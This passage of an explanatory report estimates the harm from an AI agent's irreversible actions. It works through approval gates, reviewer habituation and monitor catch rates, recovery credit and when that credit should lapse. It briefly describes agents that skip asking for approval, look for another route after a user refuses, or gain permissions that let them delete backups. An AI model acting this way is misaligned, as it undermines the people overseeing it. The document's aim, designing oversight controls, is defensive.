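That is nearly ten times the first estimate. Irreversible actions are 1% of the agent's actions but account for 98% of the expected harm. Even if the agent instantly corrected all its other errors, the total expected harm would still be 50,000.

A short trial could easily miss this. The chance that all 100 irreversible actions in a day are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so more than a third of one-day trials would show only the small errors, most of which the agent corrects.

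### What an approval gate adds, and how it fails

An approval gate makes the agent wait for permission before it acts. If the shop puts one in front of the 100 irreversible actions and it stops 80% of the errors, the expected harm falls to:

90 + 900 + (0.2 × 50,000) = 10,990

The gate is a form of prevention. It lowers irreversible errors from 1 a day to 0.2, but the non-recovery probability for those that get through is still 1. If the shop measured its 1% error rate with the gate in place, that rate already includes the gate's effect.

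A gate can fail because the agent doesn't ask for approval. In tests for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, and the rate was 99.9% to 100% for critical actions such as payments. If the shop's agent asked in 91% of cases and the approver then caught 88% of the errors, the gate would stop 0.91 × 0.88, or about 80%, of the errors. The shop can avoid relying on the agent to ask by building the gate into the email tool, so that it sends nothing without a person's approval. IMDA recommends such system-level controls for riskier actions.

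The approver can also let an error through. Hyrax, a software website, reports that in a test by Anthropic, people reviewing a coding agent's commands caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The expected harm would be 44,190 if the shop's gate caught only 13.6% of irreversible errors, and 6,490 if it caught 89%. These catch rates come from coding, so they can't replace a test on the shop's emails. Anthropic also sells the product that uses the classifier. The classifier's results vary between tests. Resilient Cyber reports that on another Anthropic benchmark, the automated system missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted.

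Other evidence suggests that people review less carefully as they approve more actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and lists weak user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect on the files clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for code from GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points as they reviewed more of it. For two other agents, the rate changed by 2 points or less. Better code could explain some of the rise, although people who reviewed several agents became more lenient by similar amounts with each.

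The approval rate alone can't show whether a gate works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts in its coding agent, as a sign that manual review can become a habit. IMDA likewise suggests watching for reviewers who rarely reject anything. But the shop's agent is right in 99% of its irreversible actions, so a perfect approver would approve 99 out of 100, and someone who never looked would approve all 100. To tell them apart, the shop needs to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the approver stops.

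According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way forward after a user denies a request. An agent that is refused permission to email a customer's details might put them in a shared document instead, so the approval gate should cover every tool that can send information out.

### The price of one more approval

The shop could extend the gate to more actions, but most of the extra approvals would achieve very little. The table assumes that the gate stops 80% of the errors in every class and that people or programs correct the rest at the same rate as before.

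| Class | Approvals a day | Harm prevented a day | Harm prevented per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 100 | 40,000 | 400 |
| Compensable | 900 | 720 | 0.8 |
| Restorable | 9,000 | 72 | 0.008 |

Adding the compensable actions to the gate would prevent 720 units of harm but give the approver ten times as many requests. Each percentage point of the gate's catch rate for irreversible errors prevents 500 units. If the extra work lowered that rate from 80% to 78%, the shop would suffer 1,000 more units of harm from irreversible errors, for a net increase of 280.

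In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the reversibility rule needed about as many approvals as asking before every change, so classification alone may not reduce the number of requests. The shop may have to redesign its actions, for example by holding every outgoing email for ten minutes. If a program compares the recipient with the order during that time and cancels 70% of the misdirected emails, the non-recovery probability for this type of error falls from 1 to 0.3. With the approval gate also in place, the expected harm from irreversible errors would fall from 10,000 to 3,000, provided that the program catches as large a share of the errors the approver missed. Railway's 48-hour window for cancelling deletions works the same way.

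### A proposed procedure

The procedure proposed below combines rules from human reliability analysis with the evidence on agents. No organisation has tested it as a whole.

1. **Group actions by consequence and reversibility.** A refund of 5 dollars and one of 5,000 may be equally easy to cancel, but they belong in separate groups. The evaluator should classify each action by its effects in the system the agent will actually use, and treat an unknown action as irreversible. Approval doesn't change the class. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point by treating reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it.

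2. **Give no credit without a demonstrated path.** Every multiplier starts at 1. The evaluator lowers it only after a test in which something revealed the error, someone or something acted on it, and the correction worked before the harm began. A backup alone doesn't qualify, because nobody will use it until they know about the error.

3. **Adjust for dependence.** The best basis is a count of how many of the agent's real errors the check misses. Without one, the evaluator can use the cautious starting levels for each type of reviewer. Ghanem suggests a useful warning sign, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the two are independent. The shop's fresh copy missed 55% of the agent's errors and 10% of comparable errors by people, so its ratio is 5.5. A test with other people's errors would have made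 the copy look more than five times as reliable as it is.

4. **Test how much the answer depends on each assumption.** The evaluator should recalculate the harm without any recovery credit, with a weaker gate, and with some of the actions in the wrong class.

5. **Set the autonomy level for each class.** The person who answers for the results should fix the acceptable harm before seeing the estimates. The limit should also cover the combined effect of all classes. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, requires the decision to take account of total exposure and actions that happen at the same time.

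For the 10,000-action example, the fourth step gives these results:

| Assumption | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|
| Original estimate with the gate | 10,990 |
| Multiplier for restorable errors is 0.55 instead of 0.1 | 11,395 |
| No recovery credit for any class | 12,700 |
| Gate stops 60% of irreversible errors | 20,990 |
| 1% of the "restorable" actions are really irreversible | 55,989 |

The recovery credits lower the estimate by only 1,710 units. If 90 of the 9,000 actions labeled restorable are actually irreversible, they add about 45,000 units, because the agent takes them without approval. Such mislabeling is plausible because Sufi kept only one of the 31 restorable labels in the registry. In this example, the shop should check its labels and its gate before spending money to measure recovery more precisely.

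The shop might then arrive at the following levels:

| Actions | Autonomy level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Address changes before dispatch | The agent acts alone | The system saves the old address first, and a clerk checks a sample |
| Refunds up to 100 dollars | The agent acts alone up to a daily total | A program checks each payment before it settles |
| Larger refunds | A person approves each one | The approver opens the order before reading the agent's reasons |
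| Emails with personal details | A person approves each one, and the system holds it for ten minutes | The email tool enforces both |

The condition for larger refunds follows Ghanem's advice that approvers form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. For address changes, Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm that it has saved the old state before the agent acts. If the save fails, the action returns to its stricter class and, under their default policy, needs approval.

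### Whether to give credit at all

Evaluators could reasonably object to the second step, some because they would refuse all recovery credit and others because they would accept the agent's own corrections as readily as a backup. This disagreement matters little for the example as a whole, where irreversible errors dominate, but it can decide the outcome for one class. Suppose the shop will let the agent change addresses alone only if the expected harm is at most 500 units a day.

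| Credit allowed | Multiplier | Expected harm from 90 errors | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 900 | No |
| Only a tested program outside the agent that corrects 60% of errors in time | 0.4 | 360 | Yes |
| The agent's own corrections, as measured | 0.1 | 90 | Yes |

An evaluator who gives **no credit** for recovery can't overestimate it, and doesn't need to decide which errors a test should include. The rule is also hard to manipulate, because a developer can't make up for a careless agent by promising that it corrects its errors. Bell and Swain advise leaving recovery out of the first pass, which supports starting with this rule.

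Permanently refusing to credit recovery has drawbacks, though. In the example, a person would have to approve 9,000 address changes a day. At 20 seconds each, that is 50 hours of work every day to prevent fairly small harms, and it would distract the approver from the emails that matter. The Decoder reports that Anthropic argues mandatory approval of every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, but the calculation above supports its argument. Refusing credit also gives the shop no reason to pay for backups or better checks, since neither would change the assessment. It would also favour the shop's rival agent, which errs less often but leaves more errors uncorrected.

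**One rule is to give credit only for tested recovery that comes from outside the agent.** The strongest argument for this rule is that outside recovery doesn't have to depend on the agent's understanding. A program that reads the original order, for example, doesn't share the agent's misunderstanding of it. Shop staff can also test an outside system directly by restoring a backup and timing it, and most of the result will remain valid when the supplier changes the model. The recoveries at Replit and PocketOS both came from outside the agent.

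Under this rule, a supervisor or a program that runs hourly may catch an error only after it has done harm, while an agent can correct a wrong address within seconds. Outside checks also cover only the errors that someone anticipated. Judging by Duan and colleagues' counts, ignoring the agent's own corrections could mean giving it no credit for recovering from about half its errors.

**Credit for measured self-recovery.** If the shop has counted the agent's real errors and found that it corrects 90% in time, ignoring that count means preferring an assumption to evidence. The count already reflects dependence, and it is fairly easy to collect for common errors. At 90 restorable errors a day, the shop would have 360 within four days, if clerks can find them. Collecting 360 irreversible errors, which occur once a day, would take nearly a year, but those errors get no credit anyway.

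The main danger is that the credit encourages carelessness. Suppose the shop accepts any agent that leaves uncorrected errors in at most 0.1% of its actions. With a multiplier of 0.1, a developer can ship an agent that errs in 1% of them. If the supplier then changes the model and recovery drops to 50%, the rate of uncorrected errors rises to 0.5%, five times the limit. A more accurate agent that met the limit without credit would still meet it. People may also become less careful, as nurses did when they expected a colleague to check their work. This evidence comes from people, so it is an open question whether agents or their developers respond the same way.

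A separate limit on the error rate, counted before recovery, would reduce this danger. For example, the shop could require that the agent err in no more than 1% of its actions, however well it recovers, and lower the limit as better models become available.

The best default is to credit only recovery mechanisms that are outside the agent and have been tested. An evaluator can also credit the agent's measured self-recovery on actions that can be undone, if the measurement uses errors the agent made itself, separates timely corrections from late ones, and comes from the version now in use. For instance, recovering from the lost confirmations in *UndoBench* wouldn't count as evidence that an agent can recover from misreading a policy. To multiply the two credits, the evaluator needs the outside check's miss rate, measured on errors the agent left uncorrected.

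This default would probably be too strict for a programmer who watches an agent's every step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. A user who interrupts in time makes recovery possible. There is time to do this during a slow series of file edits, but not when an email is sent within a second.

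### When the credit should lapse

A recovery credit describes one version of an agent, with particular tools, permissions and backups. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or its environment change. A recovery credit needs a similar rule, but a change doesn't have to cancel all the credit at once.

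| Change | Credit that lapses | What the shop must do to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | The agent's own corrections, and any reviewer that uses the same model | Count errors and timely corrections again |
| New tool | All credit for actions that use the tool | Classify its effects and test a correction for each |
| Wider permissions | Any backup or check that the agent might now be able to alter | Try to reach the backup with the agent's credentials |
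| Failed restore test | Every credit that depends on that backup | Fix the fault and complete a full restore in time |

When a credit lapses, its multiplier goes back to 1. If a new model replaces the old one overnight, the multiplier for restorable errors rises from 0.1 to 1 and the expected harm for the day rises from 10,990 to 11,800, assuming that the compensable errors rely on an outside program. That increase is small, but the 1% error rate also came from the old model, and if the new one errs in 2% of its actions, the total is 23,600. The shop should remeasure both the error rate and the recovery rate, and keep the new model at a lower level of autonomy until it has done so.

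IMDA recommends that companies decide in advance which events trigger a review, such as model updates, changes to tools, a new business context, worse performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to an agent's instructions, and a full one for a new model. But even a small change to the instructions can matter for recovery credit. The single word "Wait" removed most of the blind spot in Tsui's tests, so deleting one helpful line from a prompt might bring much of it back.

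Wider permissions need particular attention because they can remove protection without changing the agent's behaviour in ordinary tests. Suppose a shop gives its agent administrator rights to fix a broken report. The agent may correct its errors as well as before, but it can now delete the backup. Ghanem lets only a person change the limits on an agent's actions, replace a model or disable a safety control. *AI-GRACE* adds that a higher level of autonomy doesn't allow an agent to expand its own privileges.

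A failed restore test should reduce the agent's autonomy immediately. If the shop relies on a nightly backup to let the agent edit customer records alone, and Tuesday's practice restore fails, the agent should need approval for those edits on Tuesday afternoon. A system can enforce this by checking the date and result of the latest restore test before it allows an edit. The shop also needs to decide what happens when no approver is available. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

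Some credits should expire on a fixed date even if nobody reports a change. Supervisors leave, refund policies get longer, and approvers who caught 80% of planted errors in January may catch fewer by June. The shop could start by retesting people every quarter and backups every month, and it should shorten those intervals if performance has fallen since the last test.
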